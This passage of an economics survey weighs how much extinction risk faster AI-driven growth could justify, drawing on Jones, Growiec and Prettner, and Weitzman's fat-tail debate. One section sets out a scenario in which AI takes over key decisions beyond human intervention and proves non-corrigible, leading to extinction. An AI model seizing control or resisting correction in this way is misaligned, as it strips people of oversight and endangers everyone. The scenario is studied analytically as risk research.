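where N is the number of people who ever live and A is their average welfare above a threshold. Setting β to 1 gives the total view when the threshold is zero, and the critical-level view when it is higher. Setting β to 0 gives the average view, and values in between are compromises. They apply no discount for impatience. Humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, a figure they take from the Stern Review, a 2007 British government report on climate change. Warming beyond 1°C adds to that chance. Because the basic risk is so low, they have to run the model for 10,000 years. Over a shorter period, they would miss so much of the benefit of survival that doing nothing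 about emissions could wrongly come out best.

With γ = 1.5, limiting warming to 2°C is better than limiting it to 3°C on the β = 1 view even if each degree adds only 1 in 10 million to the yearly chance of extinction. On the average view, 2°C is better only if each degree adds at least about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times as much.

The gap is also wide in *When opposites attract*, a companion paper in which Méjean, Pottier and colleagues compare 250 limits on total carbon emissions. When each degree of warming again adds 1 in 10 million to the extinction risk and γ = 3, the best limit is 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide on the average view, but less than 1,600 billion with β = 1. If each degree adds 1 in 1,000 instead, the strictest limit they consider, 400 billion tonnes, is best on every view. Population ethics therefore matters most when the added risk is tiny. This pattern breaks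 down if each degree adds 1 in 10, because future generations are then so unlikely to exist that consuming more now is better in the model. Méjean and colleagues call their risk figures illustrative, since there are no data to estimate them from.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds that the average view gives more weight than the critical-level view to disasters in which consumption collapses and some people survive in misery. With γ = 2 and utility of −1/c, a fall to 1 percent of normal consumption takes average utility from −1 to −100, however few people are left. The critical-level view multiplies each person's loss by the number of people alive, so if only 1 in 10,000 survive, their misery adds very little to the total. This is compatible with the finding of Méjean and colleagues because they ask what is lost when later generations never exist,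 while Millner asks how much the suffering of a small group of survivors should count.

Millner favors the critical-level view because he finds some consequences of the average and total views hard to accept. On the average view, adding a person whose life is worse than nothing is an improvement if everyone else is even worse off. On the total view, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The critical-level view avoids both, but it requires choosing a level, which Millner thinks should be done through public debate.

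Growiec and Prettner use "average" in a different sense. They add up each year's average utility, so extinction is a loss even if later people would be no better off than earlier ones. In their model, moving from this view to the total view only subtracts population growth from the discount rate. With a discount rate of 3 percent and population growth of 1 percent, this raises the value of an endless future from 33 years to 50. That change is far smaller than the one Méjean and colleagues find, so readers of a model that takes an "average" view still have to check what it averages over.

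### Can a remote future outweigh everything else?

Parfit expected the Earth to remain habitable for at least another billion years. With a constant population and no discounting, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million would then be worth 100 years of life for each person alive today. That is more than the roughly 40 years they have left on average. Tarsney and Thomas (2022) note in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that views which add up value life by life tend to put humanity's long-term survival far ahead of the interests of the present generation. Critics call such arguments "Pascal's mugging", because a minute chance of an enormous loss can justify almost any demand. In *Existential risk from transformative AI*, Growiec (2024) considers whether the case for reducing existential risk is a Pascal's mugging.

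Discounting removes the problem. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent a year, the same reduction is worth 26 minutes of life per person, and at 1 percent it is worth about 5 minutes. Many philosophers object to giving people less weight merely because they live later, but including the risk of extinction from other causes gives a similar result without doing so. If that risk is 0.1 percent every year, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years, and the reduction is worth 53 minutes.

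This reply depends on those other dangers persisting. If they faded after a century or two, the expected future would again be immensely long. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that extinction risk poses a major challenge to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should be a leading concern today. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* disputes this.

Another reply is to cap the value that future people can add, as Jones in effect does by counting only one generation. Extinction can then be a few times worse than the deaths alone, but it can't outweigh every other concern. But near the cap, the value of saving a future population depends on how many other people there are, including people the decision doesn't affect. Millner rejects the average view partly for this reason.

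A long and prosperous future could dominate the calculation on the average view as well, if everyone who has ever lived is counted. Alexandrie and Eden cite a result by Tarsney and Thomas that average and similar views lead in practice to the same choices as additive ones when enough people are unaffected. Each new life that is better than the average of those already counted then raises the average by roughly the same small amount.

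## How much catastrophic risk would faster growth justify?

The utility functions that put a price on avoiding extinction can also answer the reverse question, which is how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Let V₀ be the value of life without AI and V_AI its value with AI if humanity survives, on a scale where death is zero. If δ is the chance that AI kills everyone, AI is worth having as long as

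(1 − δ) × V_AI ≥ V₀

The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − V₀ / V_AI

An AI that made life 10 percent better would justify a catastrophic risk of up to 9 percent, and one that made life twice as good would justify up to 50 percent. The hard part is deciding how much extra consumption improves life.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, uses the constant-relative-risk-aversion function with an added constant, ū, for being alive:

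u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

He sets today's average consumption at 1 and chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption ($250,000 against about $40,000). This makes ū 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3, so a year at today's average consumption has a utility of 6 in each case. His later paper on safety spending uses a higher figure for consumption, which lowers the ratio to about 4.5.

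The table applies the cutoff to a simple gamble. If people survive, their consumption rises at once and stays at the new level. Without AI, consumption stays where it is today.

| Rise in consumption | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10-fold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| 55-fold | 40% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

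With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, so a large enough increase in consumption justifies any risk short of certain death. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7 however rich people become. Utility is bounded like this whenever γ is above 1. Americans today (c = 1) are already at 6, so even infinite consumption would raise their utility by only a sixth.

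### How long to leave AI running

In Jones's first model, people choose how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. For simplicity, he assumes that people face all the risk at the start and that survivors then consume at the higher level forever, without further growth.

One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g and brings a chance δ of losing everything. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

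v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

People should keep AI running until v reaches g/δ, which is 10 in this example. The value of v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from an extra dollar.

With log utility, v is 6 + log c and reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, over which people would accept a 33 percent risk of extinction. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher. People would then switch AI off after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk. With γ = 3, they would switch it off after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2 percent risk.

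If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so people should never switch AI on, whatever their γ. In this model, the value of life affects both whether to start and when to stop, while γ affects only when to stop. At the later value-of-life ratio of 4.5, people with log utility would run the AI with the 2 percent yearly risk for five years and accept a total risk of about 10 percent. They would run the safer one for 55 years and accept 42 percent. Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", so the one-in-three figure is best read as an illustration of what log utility implies.

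The value of life also differs between people. With γ = 2, someone with half the average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of her own consumption, and would start using AI at any yearly risk below 4 percent. Someone with twice the average consumption values a year of life at 13 years of her own consumption, and would refuse any yearly risk above 0.8 percent. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that poor countries may be more willing than rich ones to accept the risk. He also warns that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

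### Adopting AI for good

Jones's second model offers a single choice between adopting AI permanently and never using it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and each person has a 1 percent chance of dying each year. People discount the future by a further 1 percent. With AI, the whole risk of extinction comes at the moment of adoption. His results are these:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
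|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The cutoffs for infinite consumption are lower than in the simple gamble because in this model people would get richer even without AI. This ordinary growth halves the acceptable risk from 14.3 to 7.1 percent when γ = 2, and cuts it to a third of its earlier value when γ = 3.

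When γ is 1 or lower, people would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and sees his reaction as consistent with many economists' use of values above 1. His reaction is a judgment about which conclusions are tolerable, since nobody has observed how people value unlimited wealth.

### Longer lives

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite consumption does when γ is 2 or 3. The ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of extra years of life, because each one is worth about as much as the last. In Jones's model, the lower death rate cuts the total rate at which people discount the future from 2 to 1.5 percent, which raises the discounted years ahead of them from 50 to 67. This increase of a third is enough to offset a one-in-four chance of losing all of those years. With γ = 2, people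 would accept a risk of about 26 percent for the longer lives even if AI added nothing to growth.

The size of this effect depends on the model's unrealistic assumption that the death rate is the same at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Real death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult life, so halving them at every age would add only about eight years. For someone who has 40 years left and discounts at 1 percent, eight more years would justify a risk of about 14 percent. That is still more than people with γ = 2 would accept for any amount of growth in this model, but about half of what Jones finds.

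Jones also considers people who hardly discount the future. If AI doesn't lengthen their lives, the risk they would accept falls towards zero, because they would be risking an almost endless future for a limited gain. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. This higher figure comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. When Jones fixes the number of births instead, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50 percent.

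### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Extinction comes at once or not at all in Jones's second model. Growiec and Prettner also consider AI that kills everyone later. They describe four steps, each with its own probability:

1. Transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people (p₁).
2. It takes over the important decisions, and people can no longer intervene (p₂).
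3. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, which leads to extinction (p₃).
4. If its goals are good at first, it proves non-corrigible, meaning that it can't correct them when circumstances change, and extinction follows later (p₄).

The total probability of doom is then

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If every step has a probability of one half, this comes to 19 percent. The good outcome, "cornucopia", requires a takeover by an AI whose goals are good and stay good.

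They assume that very fast growth is impossible without a takeover, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. In the main comparison, consumption grows by 30 percent a year after a takeover and by 1.75 percent without one. With a discount rate of 3 percent and their preferred γ of 1.5, society should accept a takeover only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. An earlier version used γ = 2 as its baseline and put the limit at 0.001 percent, so the change of γ raised the acceptable risk almost 300-fold.

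The April 2026 version also finds that society should accept an AI that is certain to kill everyone, as long as it does so at least 196 years after the takeover. In the earlier version, the minimum was 379 years. This result comes from discounting at 3 percent a year, which means that everything after the first 196 years makes up only 0.28 percent of the value of an endless future. With log utility, certain extinction would be acceptable after only about 42 years. Many people would see this as a reason to reject a 3 percent discount rate for such decisions.

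If a well-meaning AI might go wrong after 50 years, the highest acceptable probability of that happening is 1.2 percent, about four times the limit for an immediate risk, again because of discounting. If instead the yearly danger keeps rising with consumption, society should essentially never accept a takeover unless γ is about 1 or lower.

### Why the tolerated risks are so different

At γ = 2, people in Jones's second model would accept a 4.9 percent risk for 10 percent growth, while people in Growiec and Prettner's model would accept a risk of about 0.001 percent for 30 percent growth. This gap comes almost entirely from the difference in the value of being alive between the two models.

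Jones infers the value of a year of life from small risks of death, while Growiec and Prettner derive it from a subsistence level of about 1/47,000 of today's consumption. With log utility, their method makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption, not far from the official figures. This rises to about 430 years of consumption with γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 with γ = 2.

For someone who consumes $40,000 a year and has 40 years left, γ = 1.5 implies a value of a statistical life of about $690 million. She would want an extra $69,000 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying at work, while wage studies suggest about $1,000. The last column of the table keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but values a year of life at six years of consumption, as Jones does.

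| γ | Highest acceptable immediate risk, zero utility at subsistence | Same, with a year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

The conclusion that AI must be "almost" completely safe therefore depends on a value of life far above any that economists have measured. With a more ordinary value, society would accept risks of several percent but would still reject the 30 percent risks that some experts consider plausible, at least if γ is 1.5 or more.

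Jones's approach gives implausible results at low levels of consumption. With γ = 2, utility reaches zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and with γ = 3 at about $11,000. Most people in the world live on less than that, and they don't regard their lives as worthless. Log utility avoids this problem because it reaches zero at about $100 a year. It also roughly matches the price of small risks, but it leads to the one-in-three gamble.

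A utility curve could fit all of this evidence by being logarithmic at low incomes and flattening out at high ones. The acceptable risk would then depend on where the curve flattens, which nobody has data on because it would be above the incomes people have today.

### What the value of life reveals about γ

How the value of a statistical life changes with income gives some indirect evidence about γ. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari, 2023) points out that under Jones's utility function, a 1 percent rise in consumption should raise the value of life by γ + 1/v percent. Studies find a rise of 0.5 to 1 percent. Since v is about 6, γ should be between 0.3 and 0.8, so utility would be unbounded. With γ = 2, doubling a person's consumption should more than quadruple the value of her life, but the studies suggest that it rises by a factor of 1.4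 to 2.

This is a serious challenge to the cautious results, though such a low γ implies absurd advice about AI. In Jones's first model, any γ below 0.9 means that people should never switch AI off, even though extinction is then eventually certain. At γ = 0.8, the chance of survival falls by 1 percent a year while survivors' utility eventually grows by 2 percent a year, so expected utility rises without limit. The most likely explanation is that a curve that fits the differences between today's incomes stops fitting when consumption is thousands of times higher. In that case, we can't use the studies to infer how people would value consumption that high.

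Low values of γ are also a problem in Growiec and Prettner's model. With γ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 3 percent, a future with 30 percent growth has infinite value, which is why society would accept any risk. If the discount rate is instead 0.2 percent, ordinary growth has infinite value too, and the model can't be used to compare the two futures.

They prefer γ = 1.5 but include the lower values partly because a few company leaders may make the decision for everyone. Those leaders may be unusually willing to take risks, or may feel that competition forces them to. In either case, a low γ helps predict what will happen, but it is a poor guide to what would be best for the public, who would bear the risk without having chosen it.

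### One number for three attitudes

Both studies use a single parameter, γ, for attitudes to wealth, time and extinction, but a person's attitudes to these could easily imply different values of γ. Someone might think that a 55-fold rise in consumption would improve her life as much as log utility implies, yet be much more cautious about extinction than about ordinary risks.

To represent this, suppose she takes the square root of each future's value before weighting it by its probability. The square root is an arbitrary choice. In the simple gamble with log utility, the two futures are worth 6 and 10, so the cutoff was 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent. With the square root, it falls to 1 − √(6/10), or about 23 percent, even though she enjoys wealth exactly as much as before.

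Growiec and Prettner suggest that future work should use Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, which Barro used to separate aversion to risk from attitudes to time. Even with these preferences, someone would have to set a value on being alive and decide whether humanity should treat the risk of its own extinction as a worker treats the risk of an accident.

### Paying for safety instead

Growiec and Prettner also ask what people would pay if nobody could stop AI but money could make it safe. With log utility, people would give up about 70 percent or more of their consumption every year, forever, to remove an immediate 10 percent risk of extinction. This holds at all the growth and discount rates they test. With γ above 1, people would give up almost all their consumption. These results hardly differ between versions.

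Rapid growth makes payments this large much easier to bear, even though they seem impossible. If consumption grows by 30 percent a year, someone who gives up 87.5 percent of it to remove a one-in-ten chance of death reaches every level of consumption seven years later than she otherwise would. If growth were only 5 percent a year, she would pay 71 percent, which amounts to a delay of about 25 years.

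Under the main assumptions, people would pay 92 percent of consumption to prevent an extinction that is certain to occur 100 years after the takeover. They would pay 94 percent to remove a 10 percent immediate risk combined with a 10 percent chance of extinction 50 years later. If both risks are 1 percent, they would pay 25 percent under the main assumptions and at least 12 percent under every combination of growth and discounting.

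Growiec and Prettner link the last case to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the total chance of doom below 0.01 percent, and conclude that even someone with his views should pay at least 10 percent of consumption. This figure is too high because the two 1 percent risks apply only after a takeover, and their own illustration of his view puts the chance of a takeover at 1 in 200. At a total risk of 0.01 percent, the payment would be about 0.14 percent of consumption. That is still much more than the "close to zero percent" that they say the world now spends on AI safety, so the smaller figure also supports their case for spending more.

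### What happens without AI

Both studies compare AI with a future of steady growth and no extinction risk. Changing this baseline can alter the acceptable risk as much as changing γ does.

The economy may grow more slowly if people reject AI. Jones argues in the SIEPR article that AI could make up for falling birth rates by producing the new ideas that a shrinking population would not. If growth without AI were zero instead of 2 percent, the acceptable risk in his second model with γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 12 percent.

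The acceptable risk from AI also depends on how AI affects other dangers to humanity. If AI leaves them unchanged, they only add to the discount rate, but AI might reduce them by designing vaccines or enforcing disarmament. Suppose that humanity otherwise faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, the figure from the Stern Review, and a well-behaved AI would eliminate it. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, the acceptable risk from AI would then rise from 0.28 to about 3.5 percent. But they argue that AI could also increase these dangers, for example by designing pathogens, and that the risk from AI itself is probably far larger than all of them.

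There may also be a safer way to use AI. Growiec and Prettner's list of outcomes includes powerful AI that stays under human control and raises growth by less. If this offered 5 percent growth with no risk of extinction, the case for a takeover would weaken. With γ = 1.5 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, the acceptable risk would fall from 16 to 10 percent.

Ordinary growth matters even more in Jones's first model, where all growth ends when people switch AI off. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an essay for the effective altruism community, adds growth of 2 percent a year after that point and spreads the risk over the years in which AI runs. With γ just above 1, 10 percent growth from AI and a 1 percent yearly risk, people would run AI for 15 years instead of 37, and the total risk they accept would fall from 31 to 14 percent. Jones's one-in-three gamble therefore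 depends on the assumption that growth stops without AI. The discount rate also matters, since with log utility and a rate of 1 percent, people would have no reason to switch AI on.

The same essay also considers waiting six months before using an AI that offers 30 percent growth at a yearly risk of 1 percent. If the pause lowers that risk by a twentieth or a tenth, it raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by a tenth. In those cases the pause raises the value of the future by as much as 3.3 percent, and in the others it lowers it by about 0.4 percent or less. In August 2025 a correction reported that the essay's code had missed some cases in which a longer pause was best. Jones likewise notes that waiting may be the right choice as long as research can still lower the risk, and that his cutoffs apply once it no longer can.

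## What if the worst losses have no known limit?

The calculations so far take the probability and size of a catastrophe as known. For an event that has never happened, both are uncertain, and in some models that uncertainty makes the expected loss infinite. Society would then seem to have reason to give up almost everything to prevent the event. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change could be such a case. The dispute that followed matters for AI because an AI catastrophe could also exceed anything on record.

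### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. With a thin tail, the probability falls at least exponentially as outcomes get larger. With a fat tail it falls more slowly. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares one of each for global warming by the end of the century:

| Warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
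|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

At 4.5°C the thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions give almost the same probability, but at 20°C the fat-tailed one gives a probability nearly 400 times as high. It is hard to tell from data which is right, because the two differ most where there are no observations.

### When the expected loss is finite

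Barro and Jin (2011), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, measure the tail of past economic disasters. They define the size of a disaster, z, as normal consumption divided by consumption in the disaster, so z is 2 if consumption halves. They then fit a power law, in which the chance that z exceeds some level x is proportional to x^(−α). A lower tail exponent, α, means a fatter tail.

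When γ is above 1, the loss of utility grows roughly in proportion to z^(γ−1). Each further halving of consumption therefore divides the probability by 2^α and multiplies the harm by 2^(γ−1). Expected utility is finite only if the probability falls faster than the harm grows, which requires

α > γ − 1

Suppose γ is 4, so that each further halving is eight times as bad as the one before. If α is also 4, each halving is a sixteenth as likely as the one before, so it adds half as much to the expected harm, and the total is finite. If α is 2, each halving is a quarter as likely, so it adds twice as much, and the total is infinite.

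Barro and Jin used 99 falls in consumption and 157 falls in GDP. A single power law predicted too few of the deepest disasters, so they gave those a separate exponent. They estimated an exponent of 4.16 (95 percent confidence interval 2.66 to 6.14) for falls in consumption of more than about 28 percent, and 3.53 (2.39 to 6.07) for the deepest falls in GDP. Brzeziński (2013) replicated their results with more data and a more refined method in *Relative risk aversion and power-law distribution of macroeconomic disasters*.

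The next table assumes that consumption always recovers after one year. It shows how much people would give up every year to eliminate the deep falls in consumption, which have a probability of 0.77 percent a year.

| Tail exponent | Welfare cost, γ = 3 | Welfare cost, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.14 (top of the interval) | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 4.16 (best estimate) | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 3.1 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 3.01 | 1.8% | 48% |
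| 2.66 (bottom of the interval) | 2.5% | everything |

The uncertainty about the tail hardly matters when γ = 3, but when γ = 4 the data are compatible with both a cost of 1 percent and an infinite expected loss. Only 22 of the falls in consumption are deep enough to be used in estimating the tail exponent, so the interval around that estimate is unlikely to narrow soon.

Barro and Jin prefer a γ of about 3. They choose the γ that explains the extra return on stocks, and in their model that return is finite only if α is greater than γ, so their method could not have produced an infinite result.

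A new kind of disaster could have a much fatter tail than the old ones. Even at a probability of 0.01 percent a year, it could make the expected loss infinite, and Barro and Jin's roughly 5,000 annual observations would probably contain no example of it. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks* took an earlier estimate of the exponent, near 5, as a sign that downturns don't threaten civilization. That is reasonable for downturns like those on record, but we can infer little from it about a danger with a different cause.

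### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the fat tail comes from having limited data. The argument, which he called the dismal theorem, has four steps. In its simplest version they are:

1. Consumption about two centuries from now is uncertain. Its logarithm follows a bell curve, which has thin tails. People know the average but not the spread.
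2. They estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, which might be the results of scientific studies. However many they have, they can't completely rule out a very large spread.
3. They average the bell curves for all the possible spreads, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The result looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. With ten observations, a fall of five estimated standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 3,700. If they knew the spread exactly, it would be 1 in 3.5 million.
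4. They ask how much consumption they would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. This depends on the average of c^(−γ), the value of an extra unit at each possible level of consumption c. As the logarithm of consumption falls, this value rises exponentially, while the probability falls only as a power. The average is therefore infinite for any γ above zero.

Here the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes the tail so much fatter than Barro and Jin's that the size of γ doesn't matter. More data make the tail thinner, but never thin enough for the size of γ to matter.

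The infinity comes from extremely low levels of consumption. Suppose γ is 2 and the probability of m successive halvings is proportional to 1/m^20. Each halving adds less to the average than the one before until about the 14th, after which each adds more. By then, someone who used to consume $50,000 a year has $3. Nobody could live on that, so the result depends on how the model treats death.

### Putting a value on civilization

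Weitzman gets a finite answer by assuming that people die if consumption falls below some minimum. He derives the minimum from a number λ (lambda), which resembles the value of a statistical life but stands for the value of civilization, or even of life on Earth. It is measured per person, in multiples of normal consumption. If normal consumption is 1, the minimum is

D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1))

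With γ = 2, the minimum is about 1 percent of normal consumption if λ is 100, his rough figure for an ordinary statistical life, and about 0.1 percent if λ is 1,000. In his example, where λ is 1,000 and the probability of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5 percent, people would give up 83 percent of their consumption to avoid that risk.

With γ = 2, the share is qλ/(1 + qλ), where q is the probability. It is a share of a single period's consumption, which means one year's if λ is measured in years. The last column of the table instead spreads the payment over forty years, without discounting.

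| λ, in years of consumption | Share of one year's consumption | Share of each year's consumption for forty years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 56% |
| 100,000 | 99.8% | 93% |

Spreading the payment makes Weitzman's example much less alarming, but the answer still depends on λ, which nobody can measure and which rises with the number of future people who count. Weitzman accepted this and argued that any way of removing the infinity leaves a large number that depends on an assumption nobody can defend with confidence.

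He wanted economists to study the worst outcomes more closely and to look for ways of limiting them quickly in an emergency. He did not conclude that society should spend everything on the climate. He also warned that a simulation can miss most of the danger if it draws too few extreme cases or stops at moderate losses. He thought it should include losses of 99 percent of consumption or more. An economic model of AI risk that includes nothing worse than a depression has the same defect.

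### Are the conditions too special?

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. According to an earlier draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), utility has to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail has to be very fat, not merely fat.

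Nordhaus illustrates the first condition with an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. No society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should. This is a convincing objection to the utility function, but it doesn't establish where the limit on the harm should be.

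He tests the second condition using falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail exponent is about 4.2 for all large falls, and he concludes that the tail is not fat enough to cause trouble. But he treats an exponent of 3 as safe unless γ is at least 4, which mixes up two ways of counting the exponent. In his model, a sure unit of consumption has infinite value once γ equals the tail exponent, so an exponent of 3 is safe only if γ is below 3. For the deepest falls he estimates an exponent of only about 2.4, which gives an infinite expected loss for any γ above 3.4. That estimate has a wide margin of error, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. The historical record therefore doesn't settle whether the tail is too fat.

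Nordhaus also uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Weitzman replies that this does not limit the harm, since nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do. He compares two damage curves that are almost identical for moderate warming. Both give a loss of 3 percent at 2.5°C, but they give losses of 42 and 50 percent at 12°C, and 66 and 86 percent at 20°C. A physical limit on warming therefore greatly narrows the disagreement about damage. The harm from AI has no comparable limit short of human extinction.

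### Limiting the value of an extra unit

Pindyck responds by capping the value of an extra unit of consumption once the loss is large enough. In his simple model, warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, and γ is 2. The table gives the value of one guaranteed unit of consumption, where 1 is its value without warming.

| Loss of consumption at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
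|---|---|---|
| 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 94% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| Never | 13.0 | infinite |

In the first row, the thin tail justifies more action than the fat one because it gives moderate warming a higher probability. Pindyck is therefore right that a fat tail alone doesn't determine how much to spend. But the lower rows support Weitzman, because with a fat tail the answer depends heavily on where the value stops rising.

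Pindyck's example also shows that an infinite value for one sure unit doesn't always mean society should give up everything, although he describes it that way. His fat tail has an exponent of 4/3, which is below γ, so the sure unit has infinite value, but above γ − 1, so expected utility is finite. Society would give up 75 percent of its consumption to prevent all warming under the fat tail and 67 percent under the thin one.

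Horowitz and Lange, and Millner, have argued that the best policy can be finite even when the first unit has infinite value. Suppose that consumption is 1 today and will be 1 in the future, except for a 1 percent chance that it will be zero. With γ = 2, expected utility is minus infinity if society stores nothing. But once it has stored some food, the worst outcome is no longer zero consumption, and the next unit stored is worth much less than the first. If everything stored survives intact, the best amount to store is a cautious but practical 13 percent or so of today's consumption, or about 3 percent if the chance of zero consumption is 1 in 10,000.

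The argument works for stores, shelters and other measures that raise consumption in the worst case, but not for measures that only make the worst case less likely, which include many AI safety measures. If a safety program cuts the chance of zero consumption from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, expected utility is minus infinity with or without it, so the model can't show whether the program is worth its cost.

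To value such a program, we need a utility function with a lower limit, as Arrow and Priebsch propose. Expected utility is then finite whatever the shape of the tail, and halving the probability of the worst case halves the expected harm from it. Weitzman (2011) later said that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities, and a limit on utility doesn't change his main practical point, that unlikely outcomes can account for much of the expected loss even when that loss is finite. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin 2018) attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to such outcomes.

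### Extinction is a finite loss

Extinction ends all consumption, but the loss is finite in models such as Jones's, which put a finite value on the rest of each person's life. Counting future people makes the loss larger, but it stays finite as long as their number is finite or later lives count for less. If no outcome is worse than extinction, the expected loss is then also finite, however fat the tail of the distribution.

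Weitzman's theorem concerns the value of a sure unit of future consumption, which is worth nothing after extinction because nobody is left to consume it. Barro and Jin make a similar point about stocks. In their formula, any chance that the world ends makes the extra return on stocks over a safe asset infinite, but no asset can pay out after the end of the world. A risk of extinction therefore makes saving for the future less valuable and preventing extinction more valuable.

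The probability remains unknown. Weitzman suggested judging each danger by how much we know from past cases and from general principles. Astronomers know much about the orbits of asteroids and how often large ones have hit the Earth. Wild plants have already gone through countless genetic changes under natural selection, which gives some reason to doubt that modified crops would overrun them. He thought climate change was more worrying than either because neither kind of knowledge does much to rule out the worst outcomes. His list of other possible disasters included "runaway computer systems", though he felt climate change was more critical. By his test, advanced AI looks more like climate change than like an asteroid, since there are no past cases to count and no accepted principle that rules out the worst.

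### A probability of 0.1 or 10 percent

Suppose one credible analysis puts the chance that AI soon kills everyone at 0.1 percent, another puts it at 10 percent, and we have no reason to favor either. The table shows what someone with 40 years left would give up every year to remove the danger. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculations for known risks of death: γ is 2, a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption, and there is no discounting.

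| How she treats the two probabilities | Probability she acts on | Share of consumption she would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the lower one | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Averages them | 5.05% | 19% |
| Averages them, with moderate ambiguity aversion | 6.3% | 22% |
| Averages them, with very strong ambiguity aversion | 8.7% | 28% |
| Assumes the worst plausible case | 10% | 31% |

Under expected utility, only the average probability matters in a single decision, because the loss is the same whichever analysis is right. She should therefore pay exactly as much as if she knew the risk was 5.05 percent. The higher estimate accounts for 99 percent of that average, so the important question is how much weight it deserves. If she gave it a weight of 1 in 10, the average would be 1.1 percent and she would pay about 5 percent of her consumption. If she gave it 1 in 100, she would pay 0.9 percent.

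Some people would instead use a figure in the middle, such as 1 percent, which is ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher one. She would then pay about 4 percent. Using 1 percent amounts to giving the higher estimate a weight of only about 1 in 11, whereas a simple average would weight the two equally.

Averaging has a different effect when the danger recurs. If the annual risk is either 0.1 or 10 percent, with equal probability, and stays the same every year, humanity has a 48 percent chance of surviving for fifty years. If the annual risk is known to be 5.05 percent, the chance is only 7 percent. Uncertainty raises the chance of survival because humanity would very probably last fifty years if the risk were low, and each year of survival is evidence that it is.

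### Ambiguity aversion and the worst case

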